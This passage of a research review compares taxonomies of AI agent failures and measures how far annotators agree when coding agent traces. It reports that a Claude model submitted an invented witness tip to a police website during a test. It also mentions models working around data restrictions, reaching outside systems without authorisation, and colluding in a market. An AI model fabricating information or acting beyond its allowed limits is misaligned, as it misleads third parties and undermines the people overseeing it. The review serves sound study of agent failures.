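The researchers also use "agent" very broadly. Their incidents include an Amazon Alexa playing loud music at two in the morning, a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, and ChatGPT inventing newspaper articles. About 65% of the incidents involved low autonomy. The cases go back to 2016, and some of the systems are not language models. Many would not qualify as agents in the studies of traces, so the 261 boundary violations can't sensibly be compared with MAST's counts, even where the definitions sound similar.

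Of the 60 cases of "no timely intervention", 54 involved high autonomy, which makes sense if people run out of time when an agent acts alone. Wang and colleagues rightly decline to draw conclusions about how common such failures are. High-autonomy incidents fall mostly in the later years of the record, so the pattern could partly reflect newer products or what journalists found worth reporting. The public record probably also overrepresents severe outcomes, consumer products and incidents covered in English-language news, and it rarely includes failures that a company caught internally.

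Records of even well-reported incidents usually lack the details these researchers needed. Neither database has a field for how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, or who bore the consequences. The researchers therefore had to infer autonomy from news reports and could distinguish only two levels. An agent whose user approved a plan in advance and an agent whose user read a summary afterwards both count as high autonomy, although only the first user could have prevented the incident.

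### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude models had exploited a software flaw or got around restrictions on data.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the main details. In an automated test, the model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. On a page about a murder, the model found a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street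 named on the page. The site contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip marked as spam and confirmed that it had never been forwarded to them. Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September.

This arguably succeeded as a test run, because the model generated a plausible task for the page and carried it out. A researcher who collected only failed runs would probably never have read the trace.

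The table below codes the incident by cause, event and harm. The labels are illustrative. They don't come from Anthropic or the incident databases, and another coder could reasonably choose others.

| Kind of label | Illustrative label | What it preserves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Instructions allowed the agent to submit forms on live websites | What to change before the next test | What the agent submitted, to whom, and with what result |
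| Event | Agent submitted invented information through another organisation's form | What the agent did, whatever the reason | Why it did so and what followed |
| Harm | False statement in a police tip system, with no known effect on an investigation | Who was affected and how seriously | How it happened and how to prevent it |

The cause is the hardest of these to settle. It could be the missing rule about forms, which suggests adding an instruction. But the model also made up a witness's memory, which suggests different training, and someone designed the test to send it to random pages on the live internet, which suggests blocking the connection. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it trusts its new monitoring, and it is also changing its training, so in practice it has not settled on one cause either.

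Anthropic's general explanation also doesn't fit this case very well. The company attributes most of the behaviours it reported to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. But Claude faced no restriction on using the police form. Anthropic says that Claude was apparently just producing example content when it submitted the tip, and was not trying to mislead anyone. A coder who applied the general explanation to every case in the report would misclassify this one.

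Coders should find it easier to agree on the event, because they can see in the log what the model submitted. An event label also groups cases with different causes. Fortune mentions a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". If that model had been instructed to stop, it failed to follow a rule, while the model in Philadelphia had no such rule. Both would count as improper form submissions, though a clearer instruction might fix only one of them.

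The harm depended largely on luck. If the tip had not been marked as spam, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, yet the cause and event labels would be the same. The harm a coder records also depends on whom the coder asks. Anthropic described the impact of the cases it had found as minimal. The police department replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. A database that includes only incidents with actual harm might omit the tip, and its users would then miss a warning about the next test.

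Each published taxonomy would capture part of this incident. None of Microsoft's seven new failure modes fits, because nobody attacked the agent, but Microsoft's original "safety" group might fit. OWASP's Rogue Agents category might also fit, though the model broke no explicit rule. A coder using Wang and colleagues' scheme could choose "unclear agent role", because the police could not have known that an AI wrote the tip. The coder could also choose "failure goes undetected", because Anthropic took more than two months to notice.

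### How many runs stand behind an incident

One false tip doesn't show how often agents do this sort of thing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents it found, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The company also investigated itself and chose not to name the organisations involved. The public knows that this tip went to the Philadelphia police because the department issued a press release. A database built from news coverage depends on such decisions to disclose incidents.

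Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had given much better figures a month earlier. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or one in 47,000 transcripts. A fourth case was in transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and automated checks flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of one in 120 million transcripts.

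The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, although incidents rose from three to four. The difference comes almost entirely from the choice of denominator. All four cases happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet, and most of the 481 million transcripts came from other settings. A more useful denominator would include only runs in which the agent could have done the harmful thing. For the police tip, those are runs in which a model came across a live form and could submit it. Anthropic has not published that number.

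## Studies that map one taxonomy onto another

Since each taxonomy captures only part of what goes wrong, the easiest way to combine studies would be a table that translates one scheme's categories into another's. Several teams have made such tables, usually with MAST as one of the two schemes. Li and colleagues at the University of Birmingham went further than most and checked their table against individual failures. The table did rather poorly, and that result is more informative than the table itself.

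### The Birmingham taxonomy

The Birmingham team extracted 397 descriptions of failures from papers from roughly the previous five years and grouped them into a first codebook. They then applied this codebook to their 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, adding a type only when several episodes showed a mechanism that no existing type covered. After each change, they recoded the earlier records. The final scheme has 65 types in 16 families.

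Each GitHub episode gets four labels. The source is "agentic" if the agent was responsible, "non-agentic" if conditions outside it were, and "mixed" if both were. The type names the mechanism, such as "tool misuse". The stage is where the failure occurred: the underlying model and its training, understanding the goal, planning, execution, or the final answer. The capability is what the agent was exercising at the time, such as reasoning or "actuation" (carrying out an action). An agent that plans to use the wrong tool has failed at the planning stage, while one that picks the right tool but sends malformed arguments has failed at execution.

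In a pilot, coders agreed at a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4. Li and colleagues attributed this largely to ambiguous cases and inconsistent readings of the finer categories. They revised the codebook and then froze it. A second annotator practised on separate material, then coded a sample of the records without seeing the existing labels. The table gives the kappas between the two sets of labels.

| Label | 150 GitHub failures | 80 failures from papers |
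|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type | 0.65 | 0.72 |

These figures are lower than the 0.88 for MAST and the 0.89 for AgentRx, but they are probably a better guide to how a newcomer would do, because the second annotator worked blind and hadn't spent several rounds negotiating definitions with the first. Under Krippendorff's convention, five of the eight would support only tentative conclusions, and the other three wouldn't support any.

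A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, also coded the full data set. Its agreement with the human labels on GitHub failure types was 0.81, higher than the second human's agreement on the sample. This does not show that the model is the better coder, because language models also suggested candidate labels during annotation, and the first annotator's choices may have drifted towards the labels a model would produce. Li and colleagues sensibly treat the model's agreement as auxiliary evidence.

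### A translation table and its errors

To compare their scheme with MAST, the team looked for a counterpart to each of their 65 types among MAST's 14 modes. Types without a counterpart covered 63% of the GitHub episodes and 67% of the records from papers. Many of these unmatched cases must be failures outside the agent, since the team classed 47.5% of the GitHub episodes as non-agentic and MAST has no mode for a broken server or a changed interface.

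In the other direction, every MAST mode corresponded to at least one Birmingham type. But MAST has finer categories for how agents work together, so converting MAST counts into Birmingham types would lose some of that detail.

The team then took 50 random episodes and judged directly whether MAST could express each failure. They judged that it couldn't in 39 cases (78%), while the table of types had implied that it couldn't in 33 (66%). The two methods gave the same answer for 36 episodes. In 10 of the other 14, MAST could express the failure according to the table but not according to the direct judgment, and in 4 the reverse was true.

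| | Case by case: outside MAST | Case by case: fits MAST | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of types: outside MAST | 29 | 4 | 33 |
| Table of types: fits MAST | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Total | 39 | 11 | 50 |

The difference between 66% and 78% could easily be chance, since it comes from ten disagreements in one direction and four in the other. The 14 disagreements are harder to dismiss, because they give a kappa of about 0.32, no better than in the pilot that led the team to rewrite its codebook. The direct check confirmed only seven of the 17 episodes that the table placed inside MAST, so by that standard, using the table to convert those 17 labels would have given more wrong answers than right ones.

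This can happen even if every row of the table looks reasonable. Suppose the table matches a type for lost context to MAST's "loss of conversation history". A storage bug that erases an agent's saved notes could fit the first type, but it has little to do with the failure MAST describes, in which an agent falls back to an earlier point in a conversation. Two definitions can be similar enough to match in a table even though some of the cases a coder has to classify fit only one of them.

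A mapping is a coding judgement, so it needs written rules for what counts as a counterpart and at least two people who apply them separately. The direct check is also somebody's reading of MAST, so it can't be treated as the truth. Li and colleagues carefully describe their percentages as "expressibility under the chosen mapping", but people who cite the 63% figure will probably leave that phrase out.

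A second comparison with MAST gives a very different number. Barke and colleagues found that four of AgentRx's nine categories have no MAST equivalent: invalid invocation, intent not supported, guardrails triggered and system failure. When they ran their automated diagnosis on 1,022 MAST traces, only 7.6% received one of these four labels. The automated labels are often wrong, but the team's own annotators got a similar result by hand, placing three of 45 runs from MAST and Who&When in the four categories.

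The share of failures that "don't fit" depends on the sample as well as the two taxonomies, so 63% and 7.6% do not show that AgentRx is much closer to MAST than the Birmingham scheme is. MAST's traces come from the sort of system that MAST describes, whereas GitHub has many complaints about broken tools. The share also varies by sample in the later revision of the AgentRx study, where the pair of taxonomies stays fixed. The same four categories account for three of 39 critical failures in τ-bench (8%), six of 42 in Flash (14%) and 13 of 44 in Magentic-One (30%).

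### Papers and bug reports show different failures

Unlike a comparison between two teams, the Birmingham study applied one codebook to two kinds of evidence, so different category names can't explain the large differences between them.

| Failure type | Share of GitHub episodes | Share of records from papers |
|---|---|---|
| External API or tool failure | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| Tool misuse | 14.9% | 2.8% |
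| Input formatting | 5.4% | 0% |
| Unsafe code execution | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| Misinterpreted perception | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Planning | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Failure to generalise | 0.1% | 4.3% |

The stages differ in the same way. Execution accounts for 77.3% of GitHub episodes but 30.7% of records from papers. This gap of about 47 points stays between 43 and 47 when the researchers weight the repositories differently, cap each one's contribution or leave out the ten largest. The gap also remains when they keep only the 22 papers that studied language-model agents empirically, so it isn't caused by a few busy projects or by the more theoretical papers.

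Researchers may worry about planning while real agents fail because of their tools, but these data can't establish that. A developer whose agent crashes because an interface has changed can send the error message to a maintainer, but one whose agent makes a poor plan may just rewrite the prompt and tell nobody. Researchers have more reason to report planning failures, which make interesting papers, than outages, which ruin experiments. Li and colleagues write that their checks "cannot distinguish an unreported failure from an absent failure".

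The search may have widened the gap. On GitHub, the team combined names for agent systems with words for symptoms, including "timeout", "crash", "wrong tool" and "invalid output". Most of these words describe things that happen during execution, and a report of a bad plan need not contain any of them. The team found that execution was the largest stage under each of four groups of queries, with shares from 51% to 89%, but the groups differ mainly in the name used for the system ("agentic AI", "agentic workflow" and so on), so comparing them reveals little about the effect of the symptom words.

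To test the taxonomy's coverage, the team later froze it and repeated their literature search for July 2025 to September 2026, which yielded 12 new studies with 69 failure records. They could place all but one record in existing types; the exception, "context collapse", may deserve a type of its own. This is good evidence that newer papers don't describe whole families of failure that the taxonomy lacks. But the new records all came from papers, and the team's own results show how different GitHub is, so the test is weaker evidence about coverage there.

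Records also fit more easily into a taxonomy with 65 types, including a general category under each source for cases with too little detail. The general non-agentic category is one of the three largest on GitHub, with 6.4% of episodes. The test would have been harder if two coders had classified the 69 records separately and had to agree on the type of each.

### One failed tool call in three schemes

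A single example makes the problem easier to see. Suppose a shop's customer asks an agent where a parcel is. The agent calls an order-lookup tool, the call fails, and the agent tells the customer that it can't find the order. The customer sees the same thing in each of these cases:

- The agent sends an email address where the tool requires an order number, and the tool rejects the request.
- The agent sends the correct order number, but the server is down.
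- The server is down for the first call. When it comes back, the agent sends a malformed request.

Li and colleagues use a similar example and code the first two cases themselves. The other entries are based on the published definitions, and another coder could reasonably code some of those entries differently.

| Case | Birmingham scheme | AgentRx | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad argument | Agentic, tool misuse, execution stage, actuation | Invalid invocation | No mode for the bad argument; perhaps premature termination, because the agent gave up |
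| Outage | Non-agentic, external API or tool failure, execution stage, actuation | System failure | No mode for the outage; perhaps premature termination |
| Outage, then bad argument | Two episodes, one of each kind above, or one mixed episode | System failure | No mode for either fault; perhaps premature termination |

A MAST coder may well record the same label three times, or none. MAST's modes describe how agents behave towards their task and each other, so the coder would look at what the agent did after the call failed. If the agent kept retrying the same request, the label would be step repetition. If its reasoning named the order number but it sent the email address, the label would be reasoning–action mismatch. These labels are worth having, but a developer can't tell from them whether to repair the agent or wait for the server.

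Failures with two faults are hard to classify under any of the schemes. The Birmingham rules split a report into separate episodes when it contains distinct faults, and reserve the mixed label for faults that jointly produce one failure or for evidence that doesn't favor either side. This probably helps explain why only ten of 1,196 GitHub episodes are mixed. Barke and colleagues allow only one category for the critical step. In one of their Flash runs, which is very close to a two-fault case, the agent couldn't reach a database and then made a syntax error in its query. The annotators noted both problems but recorded a system failure. The same run would therefore add one failure to AgentRx's counts, probably two to the Birmingham counts, and possibly none to MAST's.

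In the two simple cases, "invalid invocation" in AgentRx seems to correspond to "tool misuse" in the Birmingham scheme, and "system failure" to "external tool failure". But these matches no longer hold if the details of the case change slightly.

Say the shop renames a field in its order-lookup tool without telling anyone. The agent sends a request that was valid yesterday, and the tool rejects it with an error about an unknown field. Li and colleagues would blame the tool, because they explicitly treat a changed interface as non-agentic. Under AgentRx's checklist, the failure is an invalid invocation, because the tool reported an error in the form of the request and the problem wasn't a lost connection or a blocked login. AgentRx defines this label as the agent issuing an invalid call. The table would then translate it into "tool misuse" and shift the blame from the tool's maintainers to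 the agent.

The reverse problem arises if the agent makes up an order number in the correct format. The tool accepts the request but finds no such order. In the Birmingham scheme this is still tool misuse, since the agent invented the argument. AgentRx's "invalid invocation" no longer applies, because the tool reported no error in the request, and the natural label is "invention of new information". Tool misuse therefore maps onto at least two AgentRx categories, and a coder has to read the trace to know which one applies.

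There is some evidence that the Birmingham source label helps with repair, as intended. The largest group of GitHub episodes, 771 of them, combines the execution stage with actuation. Within this group, 61% are non-agentic and 39% agentic, so a developer couldn't tell from stage and capability alone where to look. The team inspected 50 episodes and found a visible fix for 17. Developers had fixed all ten of the non-agentic ones outside the agent, and four of the seven agentic ones inside it. This is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because the GitHub records often included the fix, and an annotator who can see that a maintainer repaired the server will tend to label the server as the source.

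### Agents that work for different people

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* studies agents that have different owners, whereas MAST and AgentRx mostly deal with agents that serve one user or organisation. The researchers, most of them at Salesforce, gave each agent its own documents, tools and instructions. In some scenarios the agents shared a goal, as when several specialists contributed to a legal memo. In others they had opposing interests, as when a buyer and a seller negotiated a contract. The team derived a taxonomy of 20 failure modes, called A²-Failures, from more than 2,500 recorded runs.

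The team compared each mode with its closest match in MAST and described how the two were related. The Birmingham researchers checked only whether a counterpart existed.

| Relation to MAST | Modes | Example | Nearest MAST mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 5 | An agent files its work before a colleague it has asked for help replies | Premature termination |
| Sharper | 6 | An agent never contacts a listed colleague who holds documents it needs | Fail to ask for clarification |
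| Reframed | 2 | An agent tells the other side something its owner would keep private | Information withholding |
| No counterpart ("native") | 7 | Agents for competing buyers collude against the rules of a market | None |

This design is better than a yes-or-no mapping because it shows how much the result depends on how strictly a match is defined. The share of the taxonomy missing from MAST is 35% if only the native modes count as missing, 45% if modes with a changed meaning also count, and 75% if only the shared modes count as matches. The Birmingham figure of 63% must depend on a similar choice about how close a match has to be.

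The reframed modes are the most instructive. In MAST, an agent fails when it withholds information another agent needs, but in a negotiation withholding information is often part of the agent's job. In one simulated lease negotiation, the seller's agent disclosed its owner's lowest acceptable price of $350,000 while confirming the agreed terms, although its instructions were to keep that price private. The resulting contract passed every check. The nearest MAST mode is information withholding, yet this agent failed by disclosing too much. Pooling the two counts under a heading such as "information-sharing failures" would combine agents that say too little with agents that say too much.

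The mapping is also questionable in the other direction. The team says that three MAST modes, including step repetition, don't arise in this setting, which is hard to reconcile with its own findings. Under "delegation without integration", it describes agents that keep asking a colleague for the same thing after hearing that it is unavailable, and whole teams of agents that repeat such requests without ever submitting their work. The team matches this mode to "ignored other agent's input", which is reasonable, but a coder who had learned MAST from its definitions could just as reasonably record step repetition.

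Two further MAST modes, task derailment and "unaware of termination conditions", don't appear in the comparison. Together they make up almost a fifth of the labels in MAST's October 2025 figures. They may be missing because these failures never occurred, because the researchers considered them ordinary weaknesses of the model, or because nobody thought about them. The team calls its mapping approximate and doesn't report that anybody repeated it independently, so the relations are best read as informed opinions about how the two schemes differ.

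### Name, scope, granularity and principle

The mismatches in these studies have different causes, and some are much easier to repair than others.

Differences of name are the easiest to reconcile. The Berkeley team has already renamed MAST's first group once, and *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) gives the same five modes another name, "agent execution issues". Comparing the definitions shows that only the name has changed. Mapping is harder when a familiar label is given a new meaning. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents seeking a consensus anchored on a midpoint. It acknowledges that the case has no clean match in MAST and settles on mode 2.4, which it explains as agents arriving at different interpretations of the same target. But MAST's mode 2.4 is information withholding,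 and agents can disagree about a target even when none of them has withheld information.

Citing the exact version and definition would prevent most of these mistakes. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on the handoffs between agents, lists which MAST modes its checks address but sensibly leaves out how common each mode is, because the percentages changed between MAST's revisions.

Two taxonomies differ in scope when one was not designed to cover something the other records. Examples are AgentRx's categories for blocked websites and dead connections, the large non-agentic share of the Birmingham data, and collusion between agents with different owners. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which analyses 22 incidents from one agent system in daily operation, also differs in scope from MAST. Its taxonomy covers failures that the operator didn't notice, whereas MAST's failures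 mostly show up in a trace as a wrong or unfinished task. In a combined table, a category outside a taxonomy's scope should be marked "not covered" for that taxonomy. If a researcher enters zero instead, MAST's traces will seem to show that multi-agent systems never lose their connection.

A mapping between taxonomies should therefore allow some failures to stay unmapped. The instructions for the model that sorts failures in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* say to mark a failure as unmapped "rather than forcing a poor fit". *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* claims that more than 130 failure descriptions from other taxonomies, including all 14 MAST modes, map to its own five types, but it doesn't mention any coders or report an agreement figure for the mapping. It also says that MAST covers design errors, that its own silent failures occur in correctly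 designed systems, and that the total failure rate is the union of the two. It is hard to see how MAST's modes can be a separate set of failures and also fall entirely within the five types. A mapping in which everything fits should make readers more suspicious, because its categories may be too broad to distinguish between failures.

Taxonomies differ in granularity when one splits a category that the other keeps whole. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, adapted MAST to single agents that operate a computer through its screen. They divided step repetition into cases where the agent can't think of another plan and cases where it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its clicks have no effect. In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Among 122 genuine failures, they attributed 20 to the planning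 problem and 36 to the unnoticed lack of effect. Adding these together gives something like MAST's category, but the two causes can't be recovered from a MAST count of 56 repetitions.

Combining fine categories into coarser ones is therefore the safer direction, and almost any set of schemes can be made to fit together if enough categories are merged. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), for example, reduces more than sixty categories from 27 papers to six clusters. But adding up counts only works cleanly if each failure has one label. MAST allows several labels per run, so the counts for two modes can add up to more than the number of runs that show either. One scheme must also be finer than the other throughout, and the Birmingham scheme is finer than MAST about tools but coarser about cooperation.

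Taxonomies are hardest to map onto each other when they sort the same failures by different properties. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, finds that existing taxonomies organise failures by the structure of the system, the stage of execution or the life cycle of a cause. A category in one such scheme can overlap several in another. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework that treats hallucination as one kind of failure, links it to four MAST modes: loss of conversation history, conversation reset, task derailment and reasoning–action mismatch. Each of these can also have other causes, so the link is many-to-many, and a count of hallucinations does not show how often any of the four occurred.

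The renamed field in the shop's order tool is a mismatch of this kind, because AgentRx's checklist classifies the failure by the error the tool returned and the Birmingham scheme classifies it by who was responsible. The information exchanged in a negotiation is another, because MAST judges it by what the other agents needed and A²-Failures judges it by what the agent's owner wanted. More precise definitions wouldn't help in either case, since the schemes' definitions are already clear. Someone has to recode the original traces under the other scheme, which is possible only if the first team published them and not just the labels.

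## How often independent coders agree

Recoding another team's traces is only worthwhile if a second coder would label them much as the first did. Most agreement figures come from people testing a codebook they wrote together. The main exception is the kappas of 0.61 to 0.79 that Li and colleagues report for a blind second annotator. Agreement in other 2026 studies ranges from 16% to 98%, mostly because researchers gave their coders different tasks and calculated agreement differently.

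### Three annotators and every step

The disagreements are easiest to see in MP-Bench, a data set that In, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, because the team kept its annotators' disagreements, which most teams resolve before they publish. The team collected 289 logs of multi-agent systems working on general assistant tasks. Of these, 169 came from Magentic-One and averaged 33 steps, and 120 came from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and averaged eight. The researchers hired three AI specialists through a freelancing site after interviewing them and checking their work on sample logs. Each specialist spent about 115 hours going through every log alone, recording for each step whether it was a failure, why, and what the agent should have done instead.

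Of the steps that anyone marked as a failure, all three annotators marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that when one annotator marked a step, each of the other two had also marked it about 48% of the time, on average, and that kappa can't be above about 0.48, however many steps the annotators left unmarked. Agreement was still much better than chance. If each annotator had marked a fifth of all steps at random, all three would have marked fewer than 2% of the steps that anyone marked.

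Annotators may disagree without any of them being wrong, as In and colleagues argue. Agents can often reach the same goal by several sensible routes, and which step looks like the mistake depends on the route the annotator had in mind. An annotator who expects the agents to search the web first may fault the decision to start by writing code, while one who accepts starting with code may look for the mistake elsewhere. A benchmark that accepts only one of these answers will score the other as an error.

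This is a good argument about choices of strategy, but the 56.1% doesn't show how many of the disagreements were about strategy. The paper calls the marked steps "failure-inducing", but annotators were instructed in writing to mark every incorrect action, including each repetition of the same mistake. An annotator who followed the instructions would also have marked a harmless slip that another agent soon corrected. Two annotators could therefore agree completely about why a run failed and still list different errors.

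Annotators also overlook problems in long logs. A step is left unmarked both when the annotator thought it was fine and when the annotator missed the problem, so the data don't distinguish the two. Showing each annotator the others' reasons and asking whether they accepted them could have separated these cases, but the procedure ended with the independent marks.

### One decisive step per run

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, asked annotators a narrower question. Their data set, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from Magentic-One, CaptainAgent and SWE-Agent (a single agent that repairs software). For each run, annotators named one responsible agent or component and one decisive step, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. An early mistake doesn't count as decisive if a later agent had the job of catching it, so if one agent invents a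 fact and a checking agent lets it through, the decisive step is the failed check. This rule prevents some disagreements, because annotators with different ideas of a good strategy can still agree on whose job it was to check.

In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step. By Krippendorff's convention, only the agent figure is high enough to support conclusions, and then only tentative ones. Agreement on the agent was bound to be easier, since the responsible agent is whichever one acted at the decisive step. Annotators who choose the same step therefore also choose the same agent, but two who choose the same agent can still choose different steps. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the step figure treats neighbouring steps as a smaller disagreement than steps at opposite ends of a run.

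The number of annotators who read each trace is unclear. The researchers write that they "evenly distributed" the traces among three annotators, which would normally mean about 73 traces each, with no overlap. But calculating alpha requires traces that at least two annotators labeled independently. The second round covered traces that "at least one annotator" had marked as uncertain, which also suggests some overlap. The two alphas could rest on all 220 traces or on a small subset.

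In that second round, the annotators discussed the uncertain traces until everyone agreed. In a third round, each checked some of the others' work, and the final labels were unanimous. The discussions may well have corrected mistakes, but the first-round alphas are a better guide to what a new coder would choose. If two annotators disagreed but were both confident, the trace would not have gone to the second round, although the third may have caught some of these cases.

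Some disagreement may come from missing information. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures in Who&When, whose logs record the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They judged that a developer couldn't reliably work out who or what was at fault in at least 21% of these failures. When they removed the inputs and system descriptions from their own traces, a language model's accuracy at naming the decisive step fell from 30% to 17%. The files given to the MP-Bench annotators also seem to have listed agents' actions without their prompts, so some apparent differences of perspective there may be different guesses about what an agent had been asked to do.

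### Agreement after rounds of revision

Discussion also raises agreement when a team uses it to revise the categories, as the Berkeley team did when its kappa for MAST rose from 0.24 to 0.92. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure for agents that carry out scientific research from first idea to written report. Three experts labelled 50 runs independently, then added, merged or clarified categories and labelled again. They reached a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round, and the final taxonomy had 45 failure patterns.

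The Berkeley annotators tested each revision on new traces, but these experts appear to have used the same 50 runs throughout, so their 0.85 is probably higher than it would have been on new runs. They report only the final round, so readers can't tell how much the revisions helped. They acknowledge that it was easier to agree that a report contradicted its own code than that an agent had failed to question its approach, and they are less confident in labels of the second kind.

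### Accepting a label and finding one

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest raw agreement. It studies agents that diagnose faults in microservices, the small programs that together make up a large online application. A fault in one service spreads to others, and the agent has to trace the symptoms back to their origin. For three of the study's labelling tasks, one annotator proposed labels with the help of an algorithm or a language model. Two reviewers separately accepted or rejected each label, and a senior author settled the differences.

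| What the reviewers checked | Labels reviewed | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path a fault took between services | 500 | 97.4% | 0.59 |
| The purpose of an agent's database query | 1,000 | 98% | 0.73 |
| The failure modes in a wrong diagnosis | 180 | 97.2% | 0.53 |

The rare-category effect also explains the gap between 97% and 0.59. For the fault paths, the reviewers accepted 96.8% and 96.6% of the proposals, and these rates are enough to reconstruct all their decisions.

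| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 477 | 7 |
| First reviewer rejects | 6 | 10 |

Two reviewers who accepted that many proposals at random would agree 93.6% of the time, so the reviewers' 97.4% agreement is modestly better than chance. Of the 23 paths that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only ten. The review was meant to find wrong labels, so the ten out of 23 is more informative than the 97.4%.

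Kappa also doesn't correct for the fact that the reviewers saw a proposed label. People tend to start from a suggestion and look for reasons to keep it, which psychologists call anchoring. Even reviewers who resist this have an easier task than coders who must choose a label themselves. Suppose an agent blames a service without comparing it with its healthy state or checking that the service's trouble began before the symptoms. Without a proposed label, one reviewer might record the missing comparison and the other the missing timing check. If they were shown either label, both would probably accept it.

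In *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026), two reviewers agreed far more often on errors they were shown than on errors they had to find. They checked 45 traces that the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro had already labelled for local errors, which don't by themselves decide how a run ends. Of the 73 proposed errors that both reviewed, they both kept 64 (88%) and disagreed on the other nine. They also looked for errors the model had missed and found 21 between them, but only five of these (24%) were on both people's lists. The gap somewhat overstates the effect of being shown the errors, because errors that a capable model missed are probably harder to see.

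Showing coders a language model's suggestions doesn't always make them agree with it more. In *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), three people sorted passages from agents' traces into six kinds, such as planning and verification. They sorted 60 passages without seeing the model's suggestions and another 60 with them. With suggestions, average agreement between people rose from 63% to 68%, but their agreement with the model fell from 76% to 67%. Strong anchoring should have raised their agreement with the model. However, the two sets contained different passages, and the second may have been harder. A better test would give the same passages to some coders with suggestions and to others without.

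Lu and colleagues also ran one check without proposed labels, in which two of the researchers independently recoded 154 failed diagnoses and assigned identical codes in 144 of them (93.5%). This is stronger evidence than the accept-or-reject figures, because a run can carry several codes and two coders would rarely match on all of them by chance. But the two coders had built the codebook together from failed runs, quite possibly including these.

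### Language models as coders

Many teams now use language models as coders, because people can't read thousands of long traces. Models coding separately can disagree as much as people do. In *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash annotated 1,821 runs in six settings, including text adventure games and group travel planning. Each model marked where a failure occurred, chose a failure mode and judged whether it was central to the outcome. Their agreement on the failure mode ranged from a kappa of 0.23 in a grid-navigation game to 0.64 in a shopping task.

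Even these figures overstate agreement, because the researchers calculated them only for failures that both models considered central and placed in largely the same steps. In the grid-navigation game, the models' central failures could be paired only about half the time. Both models also started from the same draft, generated by simple detection rules, that already suggested failure modes. A human expert later settled conflicts over central failures, so the final labels should be better than the kappas suggest. But if both models copied the same mistake from the draft, the expert would have had no conflict to settle.

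Huang and colleagues attribute the two lowest kappas to more complex taxonomies, but their own counts don't fit this well. The adventure games had a kappa of 0.30 with six failure modes, while a science-experiment setting had 0.53 with 15. The definitions for the games may be less clear, or the right label may depend more on knowing what the agent could have done.

The error labels in AlphaDiana allow a fairer comparison between models and people. Two people and a language model separately judged whether each of 17 kinds of error occurred in each of 42 failed runs, making 714 yes-or-no decisions each. The two people agreed on 86.8% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.47. The model agreed with them on 88.0% on average, with a kappa of 0.54.

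The model's labels are roughly as close to a person's as another person's would be. The model agreed with one annotator on 91.5% of decisions and with the other on 84.5%, and the second figure is lower than the two annotators' agreement with each other. The model's average agreement makes it look slightly more reliable than a person, but this is misleading because a model that merely copied the first annotator would have averaged 93.4%. When people agree only moderately, matching their level of agreement is a low standard.

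Measured agreement also depends on which reference labels are used. In the AlphaDiana experiment with passages, the model agreed with individual people 76% of the time when they couldn't see its suggestions, but matched the majority label 90.9% of the time. The second figure excludes five passages that had no majority label, which were presumably among the hardest. A paper that quoted only the 90.9% would make the task look much easier than it was for people.

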